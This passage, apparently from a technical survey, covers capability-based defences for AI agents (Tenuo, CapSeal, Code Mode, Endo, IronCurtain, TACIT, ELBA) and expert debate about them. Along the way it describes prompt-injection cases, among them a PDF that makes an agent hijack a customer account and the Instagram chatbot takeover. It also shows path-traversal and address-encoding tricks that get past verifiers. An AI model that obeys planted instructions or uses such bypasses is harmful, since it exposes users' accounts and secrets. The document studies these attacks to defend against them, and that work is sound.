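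Niyikiza considered the limits harder to get right than the cryptography. A rule that a path must start with `/data/` accepts `/data/../etc/passwd`, but the operating system reads the two dots as "go up one folder" and opens the system's password file. Similarly, `http://2852039166/` is another way to write the address where Amazon's cloud servers can get their credentials. In one of Tenuo's tests, better-designed limits raised the share of bad requests rejected from 87.5 to 100 per cent. Niyikiza also advised a second check when the system opens the file.

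This problem comes from naming resources with strings, as the macaroon example above does. A Unix file descriptor avoids it because it refers to a file that the system has already opened. With a network service, a string has to identify the resource, so the program that checks the string and the program that uses it must interpret it the same way.

Tenuo has released its code and connects to agent frameworks such as LangGraph. According to the notes on the talk, warrants ended when they expired, and Niyikiza described no way to cancel one early. Tenuo also does not try to stop prompt injection itself, so an agent can still write a false report about the logs it reads.

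### CapSeal: using a secret without seeing it

Many tools accept only an ordinary password or key, not macaroons or warrants. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) keeps such secrets in a broker, a separate program on the user's machine. The agent asks the broker for permission to do something specific, such as sending requests in a fixed format to one address at a paid service. If the broker's policy allows it, the broker gives the agent a handle, which the agent later submits with the body of its request. The broker checks the address, format, size and number of calls, adds the key, sends the request, and removes any credentials from the reply.

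The handle works only for the program that registered with the broker, because the broker uses the operating system to identify the program at the other end of the connection. Each call also needs a new sequence number, so an attacker can't record a call and send it again. Revocation is immediate because the broker looks up the handle every time. In this respect CapSeal resembles Redell's caretaker more than a macaroon. Like a powerbox, the broker has to be trustworthy, because it holds every secret. An attacker with full control of the machine could read them all, a case that Jin and colleagues exclude.

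Hiding a secret from an agent doesn't by itself limit what the agent can do with it. SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote computer, already has a feature that lets a program use a key without reading it. Jin and colleagues rejected this feature because an agent could still log in wherever the key works. Their broker instead runs the remote command itself, but only if the command starts in an approved way and the remote computer proves its identity with a key fixed in advance.

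Jin and colleagues tested a prototype with scripted tasks. When a prompt asked the agent to reveal its key for a web service, the agent revealed it in every trial with two ordinary set-ups and in none with CapSeal. That follows almost directly from the design, since the agent never has the key under CapSeal. In the other tests, no system, including the ordinary ones, leaked an SSH key or made an unauthorised call, so those results don't show whether the broker's limits would stop a misuse that otherwise succeeds. The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 to an SSH command.

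### Standards for delegation

In August, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledged that its authorisation assumes a person will approve access in a browser. They want to support agents that act for an absent user or give narrower authority to sub-agents. The November version of its roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026) says that existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived tokens, and sets the next release for 30 March 2027. That release may not include all of the planned work.

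The plan builds on standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth. One of them, DPoP, makes a client sign each request with a private key, as Tenuo does, so that a stolen token is useless without the key. Another, token exchange, lets an agent exchange its token at the authorisation server for a different one, which can carry narrower permissions. A draft called ID-JAG would let a company's login system vouch for a user to other applications, so that the user doesn't have to approve each one in a browser.

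DPoP and token exchange together could give a sub-agent much the same protection as a warrant. The main difference is that the authorisation server takes part in every delegation. This adds a delay and prevents delegation when the server is down, but the server can keep a record of every token and refuse to renew one. No one automatically receives such a record when an agent narrows a macaroon.

At the IETF, Duda, Korczynski and colleagues from Grenoble and Huawei have proposed something closer to a capability in *Self-Certifying Identity and Capability-Based Delegation for Autonomous AI Agents*. An agent's identifier is a hash of its public key, so the agent can prove that the identifier is its own by signing with the private key. The organisations behind two agents negotiate and both sign a capability that names the agents and sets the limits of the job. The agents then prove their identities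 to each other and use the capability. The group's slides, presented at a session for early ideas, include no test results and no method of revocation. The capability names one client agent, so a sub-agent would presumably need a new one.

| Design | What the check covers | Who checks | How access ends | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP with OAuth 2.1 | the intended server, the scopes and the expiry time | each MCP server | expiry, or revocation of the whole token | in use, but optional |
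| Semgrep's A2A proposal | the resource, operation and expiry time | the server that issued the capability | expiry, or revocation by a method not yet specified | proposal |
| Tenuo warrants | the arguments, the chain of signatures and the holder's key | any verifier near the tool | expiry | released software |
| CapSeal | the program calling, the destination, the format and the number of calls | a broker on the user's machine | immediate revocation, or expiry | research prototype |
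| Grenoble and Huawei | the two agents' identities and the limits of the job | the agents and their providers | not specified | early proposal |

### Valid calls that nobody wanted

In *After the identity fix* (2026), a commentary in SC Media, the engineer Nik Kale describes a user asking an agent to summarise a PDF. Hidden instructions in the PDF make the agent change a customer's email address to the attacker's and trigger a password reset. Every credential is narrow, short-lived and properly delegated, and every check succeeds. The checks establish who is making the request and what that agent may do, but not whether the user asked for either action.

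A credential limited to the task would stop this attack, because summarising a PDF requires no right to edit customers' records. Kale's point applies where the agent needs that right for another part of its work. The proposed remedy is for the harness to attach to each tool call a signed record of the user's request and the operation it calls for. The tool then compares that operation with the one it is about to perform. This would stop the PDF attack, but the harness has to determine the right operation in advance, which it can't do if the user has asked the agent to deal with whatever the accountant wants. The record also specifies only the operation, so the tool would still send Bob's document to the false address in the meeting notes.

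Kale also suggests splitting risky actions between two tools, one that drafts a change and one that commits it. The second tool checks that the draft is recent and, if the developer chooses, asks a person to approve it. Without that approval, an injected agent could create the draft and commit it a moment later.

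## 2025 to 2026: what capability veterans built for agents

In most of these credential designs, the agent names a resource with a string and a verifier decides whether to accept it. Some engineers who had worked on capability systems before language models existed instead have the model write a program that can act only through the objects it receives.

Kenton Varda designed Cap'n Proto, a capability-based protocol that lets programs call functions on other computers. He also works on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code in Cloudflare's data centres, and he adapted Workers for agents in September 2025.

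### Code Mode

In an ordinary agent, every tool result goes back into the model's context before the model can pass it to the next tool. Varda and Pai argued in *Code Mode* that this wastes tokens. They also argued that models aren't very good at tool calls, because developers train them on made-up examples of tool calls, whereas models have seen real code from millions of projects. Code Mode therefore converts the tools on the connected MCP servers into TypeScript functions. The model gets a single tool, which runs code, and writes a program that calls those functions.

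If a user asks what Alice has said in a chat room, the program can fetch the last 1,000 messages and return only hers, so the model doesn't have to process the rest. Varda, Pai and Gupta, in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* (2026), reported that converting an MCP server to work this way can cut token use by 81 per cent. Cloudflare's own MCP server covers the company's entire programming interface in under 1,000 tokens, because the model is given only two tools, one to search for functions and one to run code. These figures measure token use rather than security.

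The security comes from how the program runs. Cloudflare's worker loader starts each program in a new isolate, a separate instance of the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Here is a simplified call, with invented names, for the mail assistant:

```
LOADER.load({
  modules: { "agent.js": codeFromModel },
  env: { INBOX: todaysMail },
  globalOutbound: null
})
```

The last setting cuts the program off from the network, so the usual functions for contacting a website produce errors. The `env` line lists everything outside the isolate that the program can use, here one object called `INBOX`. Cloudflare calls such an object a binding. When the program calls `INBOX.list()`, the call goes to a supervisor, which is ordinary code outside the isolate. The supervisor adds the access token and forwards the request to the mail server. The program never receives the token, so it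 can't leak it.

Varda (2025) announced the loader in *Sandboxing in Cloudflare Workers* on friam, a mailing list and regular call for people interested in capabilities, and described its permissions as capability-based. That term fits the loader's permissions much better than it fits CaMeL's tags, which Miller had refused to call capabilities. A binding both names the mailbox and carries the right to use it, and a program without a binding for the payment server can't reach that server by writing its name.

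However, Code Mode does not provide least authority by itself, because it gives the program a binding for every MCP server the agent is connected to. If the mail server offers both reading and sending, a program can do both. Code Mode also lacks CaMeL's main protection, because the model reads whatever its programs return. If the first program returns the stranger's invoice, the model may write a second program that sends out the bank's letters. To prevent the theft, the developer has to supply an `INBOX` with functions to list and read messages but none to send them.

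### Leaving functions out instead of filtering requests

Cloudflare opened the loader to all its paying Workers customers in 2026, under the name Dynamic Workers. Varda and colleagues recommend that developers write a small interface for each job. A developer who wants an agent to read a chat room but not post in it can leave out the function that posts.

Alternatively, the program can send ordinary web requests for the supervisor to inspect. Dynamic Workers support this too, and the supervisor can add a key to each outgoing request, much as CapSeal's broker does. But the supervisor then has to work out what each request would do, which is hard because web requests have many headers and parameters that can change their meaning. Tenuo had the same difficulty with file paths and web addresses. The model also isn't told which requests the filter will block, whereas a TypeScript interface lists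 the available functions.

Isolates make it practical to give each task its own set of bindings. An isolate uses a few megabytes of memory and starts in a few milliseconds, about 100 times faster than a typical container. Containers are the usual way to separate programs on a shared server, but their slow start tempts developers to reuse one for several tasks. Cloudflare can create an isolate for a single piece of code and then throw it away. Zite, a company whose users build business applications by chatting with a model, runs each automation in its own Dynamic Worker with access only to the services it needs, and reports millions of runs a day.

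Isolates contain code less securely than virtual machines do, though. Varda and colleagues acknowledge that security bugs are more common in Chrome's JavaScript engine than in the software that separates virtual machines. Cloudflare adds a second sandbox and installs security fixes within hours. A program that broke out of both layers would no longer be limited to its bindings.

### Hardened JavaScript

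Cloudflare keeps programs apart by running them in separate isolates. The open-source framework Endo makes JavaScript itself safe enough for untrusted programs to share objects with each other. In ordinary JavaScript, a library can usually contact the network without permission, and it can alter built-in functions that the rest of the program relies on. For example, a library that changes how lists work can read whatever other code puts in a list.

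Hardened JavaScript adds a lockdown step that freezes the language's shared built-in objects. It also adds a `harden` function, which freezes an object that a programmer wants to share, so that the recipient can use it but not tamper with it. Its third addition is the compartment, which runs code that can reach only the objects the compartment's creator supplies. JavaScript already prevents a program from making a working reference by guessing an address, so with these additions an object reference becomes an object capability in Miller's sense. Agoric, where Miller works, and MetaMask, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet, use Hardened JavaScript to contain other people's code.

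### The Endo Familiar

In April 2026 the Decentralized Cooperation Foundation, which supports engineers working on Endo, presented an agent called the Endo Familiar. Kris Kowal was its technical lead. *The Instagram Hack Was an AI Confinement Failure* (Shreves, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the agent starts with almost no authority and receives more as its work requires. The last column of the table below adds the harm that a successful injection could still do at each step.

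| Task | What the agent receives | What an injection could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Read its instructions | read access to one document | mislead the agent about its job |
| Record a result | write access to one chosen file | put false text in that file |
| Count the letters in some text | a compartment in which to run the counting code | make the count wrong |
| Look through a folder | a view of one directory | make the agent misreport the contents |
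| Summarise a folder on another computer | a directory served over a network connection | make the summary false |

The last directory is on another computer, but this isn't visible to the agent. It uses the directory object as before, and Endo carries the calls across the network. This lets the agent read remote files without general network access, as a binding does in Cloudflare's design.

The table treats each step separately, but capabilities can be more dangerous together. If the agent can read a private folder and write to a file that outsiders can open, an injection could make it copy the folder's contents into the file. Shreves, who favours the project, does not report any tests against attacks, so the case for the Familiar rests on its design.

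The user and the agent refer to capabilities by pet names, which each holder picks and which have meaning only in that holder's own list. The user might call a folder `tax-2026` while the agent calls it `source-files`. An email that tells the agent to delete `tax-2026` then has no effect, because the agent has nothing by that name. A pet name resembles a position in a C-list or `$VAR1` in the Dual LLM pattern, except that a person can read and choose it.

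Pet names also help protect secrets. Between computers, Endo can identify a capability by a very large random number, which works for anyone who knows it. A model with this number in its context could be tricked into sending it to a stranger, but a pet name would be useless to the stranger. However, if the email uses a name from the agent's own list, the agent can still use the wrong capability on someone else's behalf.

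### A read-only view that the agent writes

An Endo agent can also make new capabilities by writing code. Suppose it has full access to a folder and wants a second agent to summarise the files. It could write something like this:

```
const view = harden({
  list: () => folder.list(),
  read: name => folder.readText(name)
});
```

The second agent receives `view`, which has no function for writing or deleting, and it can't get from `view` back to `folder`. This is the attenuation described earlier, and it needs no special support from the folder. But if `read` returned the file object instead of its text, the second agent might be able to change the file through one of that object's functions. The first agent also keeps its full access, so the view protects the folder only from the second agent.

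Kowal's GitHub issue *Create Endo AI Agent Capp* describes a planned agent that shows the user the model's code as a request to run it. The agent can ask for capabilities in the same way and save the ones it receives. The user therefore controls every new capability, but has to notice whether `read` returns text or a file. The approval figures from Claude Code suggest that many people would miss that difference.

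Shreves applies the Endo approach to a real attack. At the end of May 2026, attackers asked Meta's support chatbot to add a new email address to other people's Instagram accounts. The chatbot sent a verification code to the new address, and when the attackers repeated the code, it gave them a link to reset the password. They took over the Obama-era White House account, among others. Shreves argues that the chatbot should never have had standing power to change email addresses.

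The chatbot was a confused deputy, but least authority solves only part of this problem. A support service for locked-out users must be able to restore access. Shreves would give the chatbot a capability to issue one password reset for one confirmed account. Some part of the system must still confirm who is asking before issuing that capability, and in this case none did so properly. The attackers said the trick failed on every account that required a second proof of identity, even if that was only a code sent by text message.

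### Foresight's grants and prize

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit founded in 1986 to promote new technologies, funded part of this work. In its *AI Safety Grant RFP* (2025), the institute asked for projects that apply least authority to AI systems, or that draw on seL4, an operating-system kernel built on capabilities. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* (2026) page lists Kowal, of the Decentralized Cooperation Foundation, among past grantees. The page doesn't give the amount, but most of the program's grants were between $10,000 and $100,000. A later version also lists Miller and Gernot Heiser, who led the development of seL4. The institute's latest call, which closed on 31 October 2026, covers local computing, coordination and science, and no longer has security as a separate theme.

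Foresight also awards the Norm Hardy Prize, named after the author of the story about the compiler. Miller proposed it in *Norm Hardy Prize for usable security* to encourage interfaces in which the easy way to do something is also the secure way. Miller argued that cooperation is voluntary only if people understand what they are agreeing to. He requested $10,000 a year for five years, plus $5,000 for costs, and suggested judging the prize by whether widely used systems adopted the winners' ideas. *apply to usable security prize by september 30*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, lists Agoric and Protocol Labs as the prize's sponsors.

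The subject matters for agents because somebody has to choose which capabilities to grant them. A powerbox handles that choice when a user opens a file, but designers still need an equivalent for a user who types "deal with whatever my accountant is asking for". No winner of the Norm Hardy Prize has produced one so far. According to Foresight Institute's *Norm Hardy Prize Winners 2025*, the latest award went to three researchers for a security label on smart-home devices. The label does well on Miller's test because it influenced a national labelling scheme in the United States, but it has little to do with agents. The institute's *Norm Hardy Prize* page listed no winner for 2026 as of 20 November.

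### IronCurtain

Niels Provos, one of the designers of OpenSSH's privilege separation, released a similar design for agents in February 2026. He explains in *IronCurtain* that it was a response to OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant that many people had connected to their private accounts with little protection. He credits Varda and Pai's *Code Mode* with pointing him to the design's foundation, which is to have the model act only by writing code against a fixed set of functions. All its actions can then pass through one place, where a program can check them.

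In IronCurtain's simpler mode, the model's code runs in an isolate with no access to files, the network or credentials. A second mode, for agents such as Claude Code that need a full command line, puts the whole agent in a container with no network. The agent can communicate with the outside only through two channels, one for tool calls and one for requests to the language model. The container holds a fake key for the language model, and a proxy outside replaces it with the real one in each request.

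In both modes, a trusted process receives each tool call and allows it, denies it or asks the user. The user writes principles in plain English, called a constitution, and IronCurtain translates them into fixed rules (Help Net Security, *IronCurtain*, 2026). In Provos's example, the constitution allows all local operations in git, which tracks changes to code, and requires approval for the rest. The rules let the agent record a change on the user's machine but make it ask before running `git_push`, which uploads changes to another computer.

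This makes policies easier to write than CaMeL's Python functions, though English can be vague. For instance, if a constitution permits "read-only" operations, the user has to read the translated rules to find out whether that includes `git_fetch`, which downloads changes without altering the remote copy.

IronCurtain can also reduce the number of approval prompts by having a model read what the user typed and approve actions the user clearly asked for. "Push my changes to origin" is enough to approve an upload, but "go ahead" isn't. The model doesn't see the web pages or files the agent has read, so an injection has little chance to influence it. It can still make mistakes, so Provos leaves this feature off by default. IronCurtain carries a warning that it is a research prototype.

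IronCurtain needs rules for anything a user might ask an assistant to do, whereas OpenSSH's monitor served one program whose job never changed. This difference led to much of the argument that followed on friam.

### One mind with every key

In *ironclaw*, Nagra (2026) shared Provos's project with friam on 27 February and called it well thought out. Rob Meijer, who was developing a programming language based on least authority, doubted that it could help much. He compared such designs to replacing a master key with a hundred separate keys, then giving them all, on one keychain, to the person who couldn't be trusted with the master key. If a single model can use every capability, an attacker who takes control of it through prompt injection can use them all too.

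Alan Karp answered that the keys should go to a powerbox the user trusts, with a separate powerbox for each agent that holds only that agent's keys. This works when the user's tasks can be kept separate. An agent that sorts photographs doesn't need the mailbox, so an injection in a photograph's caption can't get access to the user's mail. Separate powerboxes don't help when a single job needs a dangerous combination of powers. A mail assistant must read strangers' messages and send replies, so its powerbox would hold both keys, and Meijer's objection would still apply to it. The Dual LLM pattern handles such jobs better.

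Two weeks later, Meijer raised a related problem in a thread that Karp had started with *Protecting yourself from your AI* (2026). A harness could take away an agent's other tools while the agent reads a web page and give them back afterwards. But the page might instruct the agent to copy every later WhatsApp message to a certain number, and that instruction would still be in the context when the agent got its tools back. Meijer thought the only remedies were to divide the work very rigidly or to give up the savings from reusing one context.

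In that thread, Karp suggested telling the model to treat anything it finds on the web as untrusted. Miller replied that models can't reliably follow this instruction, even when they say they will, and that a model without this flaw would no longer be a language model. Ben Laurie added that a model processes its instructions, its own output and a stranger's web page as one body of text, and that no plausible training data could teach it the difference. Given GPT-5.5's results on AgentDojo, this slightly overstates how often attacks will succeed, but it is a sound argument against relying on the model for a guarantee.

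Joshua Corbin used such instructions anyway, in addition to a sandbox, to keep an agent from constantly running into the sandbox's limits. They sometimes worked too well. The agent did not reliably turn reminders in newly written code into a task list, as Corbin wanted, because the reminders arrived as tool output. CaMeL has the same trouble when a user asks it to follow the instructions in a file.

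### Grants or judgements

Karp recognised IronCurtain's approach as close to an idea he had described on earlier friam calls. In *Relevant to Jas's comments on my idea for AI agent safety* (2026), he proposed putting a proxy between an agent and everything else. The proxy would hold all the secrets the agent needs to prove its identity, use a service, or pass on and revoke access. It would sign only requests that fit the user's policy, and block the release of data the user wants to keep private. A more advanced version would also manage the agent's long-term memory.

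Jasvir Nagra objected that a system that must inspect a message to decide whether it is acceptable has already failed. In a capability system, safety should come from which capabilities someone granted and how they narrowed them, before any message exists. Nagra compared the proxy to a web application firewall, which searches incoming requests to a website for signs of an attack. The firewall filters requests without information about what the website will do with the text. Attackers disguise their requests with unusual encodings, and the firewall blocks harmless requests that look suspicious.

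Karp asked how the proxy differed from a membrane. Nagra agreed that a proxy could work like a membrane and had trouble saying exactly how the two differed. Karp then distinguished controlling permissions from controlling data. To control permissions, the proxy gives the agent a set of capabilities and acts as their caretaker. Data is harder to control once the agent has read it, but Karp thought the proxy could do a reasonable job of limiting what the agent sends out.

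Redell's caretaker also checks its switch each time someone uses it, so the timing of the check can't be the whole difference. The important difference is how much the check has to interpret. A caretaker only tests whether the switch is on, while a firewall has to predict the effect of a piece of text. Prompt-injection filters have a poor record against determined attackers, which supports Nagra's view of that method. IronCurtain's rule for `git_push` interprets more than a caretaker does but less than a firewall. It looks only at the name of the operation, so no wording can get around it, but it also can't distinguish a routine upload from one that publishes a password. It leaves that decision to the user.

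Nagra's principle is therefore a good guide when the user can decide in advance what to grant, as with Cloudflare's read-only interfaces. It can't cover the accountant's request, because some decisions can't be made until the agent is about to act.

### Information taken from a document

Laurie asked how Karp's proxy would know that an agent was trying to send out private data. Karp said that companies already solve this by labelling documents, for example as "IBM Confidential". Laurie replied that the worry was information extracted from a document, rather than the document itself. An agent could read a confidential contract and tell a stranger, in its own words, that the company will accept a lower price. The message would carry no label, and searching it for phrases from the contract would find nothing.

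Karp admitted that this would not be easy and said he could imagine several strategies, but he didn't describe them. His main point was that there is no hope at all if agents talk to each other without a proxy between them. Laurie had the stronger argument, since marks on documents don't survive rewording. But Karp's proxy handles everything the agent reads, so it could use a more robust method and tag the agent's messages as FIDES does. The message about the price would then be confidential however it was worded. If the proxy also managed the agent's memory, the tags could last from one session to the next. Tagging would also make the proxy block harmless work, as FIDES does.

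Vinícius dos Santos Oliveira joined the discussion on 5 March with an example from slides for a 2012 talk by Benjamin Pierce, who studies programming languages. A hospital wants to let researchers query its records without exposing individual patients. Removing names isn't enough, because researchers can often identify patients from the remaining details. A trusted person could approve each query, but couldn't keep up with the number of them. Oliveira thought a user who approves an agent's tool calls one at a time is in the same position. In the talk, Pierce proposed a programming language whose type system accepts only queries that protect patients' privacy.

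## 2026: type-checking the code that agents write

Martin Odersky, who created the programming language Scala, leads a group at EPFL in Lausanne that has applied Pierce's idea to agents. The group described its system, TACIT, in March 2026 and published the work at the ACM Conference on AI and Agentic Systems as *Securing Agents With Tracked Capabilities* (2026).

In TACIT, as in Cloudflare's Code Mode, the agent acts by writing a program. TACIT's compiler checks the program before it runs and rejects code that uses a capability its type doesn't allow, whereas Cloudflare's isolate only limits what a running program can reach. TACIT is an MCP server, so existing agents such as Claude Code can connect to it.

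### What a capture set records

A type describes the kind of value a piece of code handles. In most languages, a function that takes some text and returns nothing has the same type whether it ignores the text or sends it to a stranger. Scala's experimental capture checking adds to the type a list of the capabilities the function can use.

Odersky and colleagues introduce it with a program that writes to a file:

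```
def writeOutput(fs: FileSystem^) =
  val f = fs.access("OUTPUT.md")
  f.write("The answer is 42.")
```

Here `fs` is a capability for a set of files, and the `^` marks it as something to track. The second line uses `fs` to get `f`, a capability for one file, and the third line writes to it. Suppose the program also defines a function, `(s: String) => f.write(s)`, which writes the text it receives to the same file. The compiler gives this function the type `String ->{f} Unit`. The function takes text (`String`) and returns nothing useful (`Unit`). `{f}` is its capture set, the capabilities it may use.

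The compiler works out the capture set from the function's code. The set includes every capability the code uses and may include some it never uses. The compiler also tracks capabilities used through a helper. If a logging object writes to `f`, its type includes `f`, and any function that uses the logger captures the logger.

A function with an empty capture set is pure, and its type has a bare arrow, as in `String -> String`. In the restricted form of Scala that TACIT uses, a program needs a capability to write a file, contact a website or print. A pure function has no capabilities, so it can only compute and return a result. Odersky and colleagues call this local purity, because the compiler can enforce it in one part of a program while the rest still has effects.

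### Computing on a secret

The result of a pure function could still contain a secret, so TACIT also has to control where the result goes. It puts sensitive data in a wrapper called `Classified`. The operator marks certain folders as classified, and the agent's program receives the text of any file in them as a `Classified[String]`, which the program can't open.

The program can still use the wrapper's `map` function, which applies another function to the contents and puts the result in a new wrapper. `map` accepts only pure functions. An agent could use it to count the words in a secret report, but the count would be wrapped too. If the program prints the count, the agent's model receives `Classified(****)`, while the user's terminal shows the number.

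Odersky and colleagues argue that systems like CaMeL can no longer track data once it enters a model's conversation as ordinary language. This criticism doesn't apply to all information-flow designs, since FIDES tags the conversation itself. But TACIT keeps wrapped text away from the company that hosts the agent's model, which tagging the conversation would not do.

### Comparing contracts

In the paper's main example, a user wants an agent to compare some contracts and summarise what has changed. The contracts are confidential, and a clause planted in one of them must not be able to redirect the agent. The agent's program gets a document database that returns wrapped contracts, a `diff` function that compares two texts, one output file, and a second model that writes summaries. This second model has no tools and no memory of earlier requests.

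A simplified program, with some invented names, might look like this:

```
val pair    = oldContract.aggregate(newContract)
val changes = pair.map((a, b) => diff(a, b))
val summary = changes.map(text => summarize(text))
writeClassified("summary.txt", summary)
```

The first line puts both contracts in one wrapper. `diff` and `summarize` use no tracked capabilities, so the functions passed to `map` are pure and the program compiles. The last line takes the whole wrapper and writes its contents to a file in a classified folder.

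The agent's model writes this program without reading either contract, much like the Privileged model in the Dual LLM pattern. A clause planted in a contract reaches only the second model, and the worst it can do there is make the summary false.

The compiler refused this program, which an agent wrote during the group's tests:

```
githubKey.map { key =>
  println(s"GitHub API Key: $key")
}
```

Printing requires a capability, so the function inside `map` has a non-empty capture set. The compiler reports a function of type `String ->{x$1} Unit` where `map` needs `String -> Unit`, with `x$1` being the compiler's name for the printing capability. It rejects the program before any of it runs, so the key is never printed. It also rejected a program that tried to write wrapped text to a file from inside `map`.

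### Keeping a capability inside its block

A program gets access to files for the length of a block of code. The following program tries to keep that access for later:

```
val later = requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("secret.txt").read()
}
later()
```

The block returns a function that would read the file after the block has ended. That function captures `fs`, so its type has to mention `fs`. But `fs` exists only inside the block, and the type of a value that leaves the block can't refer to it. The compiler therefore rejects the program.

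The same rule covers anything the program obtains through `fs`. When one agent tried to return a list of files from such a block, the compiler rejected the code because each file captured the file system it came from. Capture checking prevents such leaks before the program starts, rather than at run time as a membrane does. However, access lasts until the block ends, and the user has no switch like Alice's to end it sooner.

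The released library also lets the agent's program name the folder, commands or websites it wants, then restricts the program to those. According to the README in lampepfl's *TACIT*, the lab's public code repository, the operator can mark folders as classified and block commands that handle files. The README lists no setting that limits which websites a program may request. A prompt-injected agent could apparently request access to the attacker's website and send it any file that isn't classified. A developer who wants least authority has to supply a narrower library.

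### What safe mode forbids and what it trusts

In *Scala 3.8.3 is now available!*, Mazur announced safe mode, an experimental feature for code written by agents and other untrusted authors. Safe mode blocks several ways around Scala's type checker. It forbids unchecked casts, which tell the compiler to treat a value as having a different type. An agent could use one to pass off a function that writes files as a pure one. It also forbids reflection, which lets a running program look up functions by name in a way the compiler can't track, as well as annotations that turn checks off and a module of unsafe features. Programs can use only those global objects and library functions that are safe themselves.

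Code in safe mode can't even print on its own, so developers give it trusted libraries, which they write outside safe mode and mark `@assumeSafe`. Scala's official *Safe Mode* documentation gives the example of a mail function that asks the user to confirm each message before sending it. The compiler treats these libraries as safe without verifying that they are. If the confirmation displayed the wrong recipient, capture checking wouldn't detect the error.

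The guarantee also depends on the compiler, the system that runs the compiled code, and the second model, which sees the secrets. If TACIT starts an outside program such as git, the compiler can't check what that program does. An agent that keeps its ordinary file and command-line tools can bypass TACIT, so lampepfl recommends turning those tools off. According to the README, TACIT enforced the safe-mode rules by searching the agent's code for forbidden patterns, and a move to the real safe mode was planned.

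The basic form of capture checking has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that safe mode still needs its own. They also leave timing leaks out of scope. A function inside `map` could run longer when a secret contains a certain word, and an observer could learn one bit from the delay. Errors could leak information in a similar way, so TACIT catches them and hides the details of any that occur inside `map`.

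### Global capabilities

TACIT allows global capabilities, which the classical object-capability model excludes because any code could use them without being given them. In the contracts example, the database and the output file belong to a global object called `Environment`, which the agent's program can refer to by name.

Odersky and colleagues consider global capabilities safe because a function's type must still list any that the function uses. A function that prints through the global `Console.out` has the type `() ->{Console.out} Unit`, so it can't be passed to `map`. Global capabilities also make existing software easier to convert. Without them, a program's main function has to receive every capability and pass it down through each function on the way to the code that uses it.

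This convenience makes security depend more on the compiler. Code that doesn't have to be pure can use any global capability by naming it, which is close to ambient authority, except that the type records the use. If a bug in the capture checker left a use unrecorded, a supposedly pure function could reach any global capability. In the classical design, the same function would still have no reference to those capabilities.

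### Tests against attacks

Odersky and colleagues built a small software project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They gave agents 12 ordinary tasks, some of which involved the secrets, such as anonymising employee reviews. They ran each task with each of 10 injections. In another 11 trials without injections, the user asked for the secrets directly or posed as someone entitled to them. The group ran every trial both with the secrets in wrappers and with them as plain text.

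| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Injection trials without a leak, wrapped | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Injection trials without a leak, plain text | 120 of 120 | 117 of 120 |
| Hostile requests without a leak, wrapped | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Hostile requests without a leak, plain text | 9 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Ordinary tasks completed, wrapped | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, plain text | 83.3% | 88.3% |

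Wrapping the secrets stopped every leak, but only 3 of 240 injections succeeded when the secrets were in plain text, so most of the measured benefit came from the trials with hostile users. The higher completion rates with wrappers may not mean much, because with plain text Sonnet often ran out of time or turns, and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

The group also ran TACIT on AgentDojo and compared it with CaMeL's published results. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

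| AgentDojo suite | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, o4-mini | CaMeL, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 56.9 | 52.8 | 59.0 | 62.5 |
| Office | 50.5 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 81.4 |
| Slack | 40.0 | 48.6 | 47.6 | 68.6 |
| Travel | 64.3 | 1.4 | 68.6 | 74.3 |

Odersky and colleagues call TACIT and CaMeL comparable. That is fair for most of the Gemini results, but CaMeL completed far more of the office and Slack tasks with o4-mini. One of the 1,926 attacks against TACIT counted as successful under AgentDojo's scoring. In that case, the agent booked the right hotel but also showed the user some reviews in which the attacker recommended another.

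Capture checking may not explain much of this result. The model was told in its instructions that actions inside `map` take effect immediately, and that it should put its "commits" where it wanted them to happen. This suggests that programs in this test could send money or email from inside `map`. If so, the main protection was that the agent's model never read the injected text, as in the Dual LLM pattern.

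### What the checker can't decide

An agent can still misuse the permissions its program has. If it has permission to change a folder of ordinary files, an injection in one file could make it delete the others, and the program that deletes them would compile.

`Classified` also records less than CaMeL's tags, because it doesn't specify who may read a value or where the value came from. If the meeting notes and Bob's document were both wrapped, an ordinary program couldn't email the document to anyone. A developer would have to write a trusted function that opens both wrappers and checks the address against the document's readers, a check that CaMeL's policy performs.

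Developers have to write the typed interface and decide what to wrap. TACIT's shared library takes about 1,000 lines of Scala, and the customer-service interfaces in the group's tests took a few hundred lines each. VirtusLab, which helps develop Scala, warns in *Safe Scala an introduction* that an agent becomes much less useful if developers classify too much. Scala's *Capture Checking* describes the underlying feature as "highly experimental and unstable", but Scala Days' *Making the AI agents safe with Scala* lists a talk that covers CapybaraClaw, an always-on assistant that builds on TACIT.

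### Other languages, other rules

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a similar system called ELBA, built in Haskell, whose types already separate pure code from code with effects. In one test, an agent compiling bibliographies could write only entries of the type `Trusted Bib`, which it had to fetch from DBLP, a database of computer-science papers. None of its 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent.

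ELBA can also use a file path as a capability. A program starts with a path for one folder and can narrow it to a file inside, but it can't turn text such as `/etc/passwd` into a path. When the program narrows a path, ELBA follows any links and rejects a result outside the folder. This avoids much of the trouble Tenuo had with paths written as strings.

ELBA defends against prompt injection with LIO, an existing Haskell library that tags data and checks the tags while the program runs. When part of the agent reads untrusted text, that part's privileges drop to those of the text's source, as David C recommended. The models resisted AgentDojo's standard Slack attacks even without these policies, so Zhou and colleagues simulated the worst case by making any part of the agent that read an injection carry out the attacker's instructions. With the policies off, 16 to 42 per cent of the injections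 succeeded, depending on the model; none succeeded with them on, in 735 runs for each of four models. The policies also reduced the share of tasks completed, from 71 to 48 per cent with Claude Opus 4.7.

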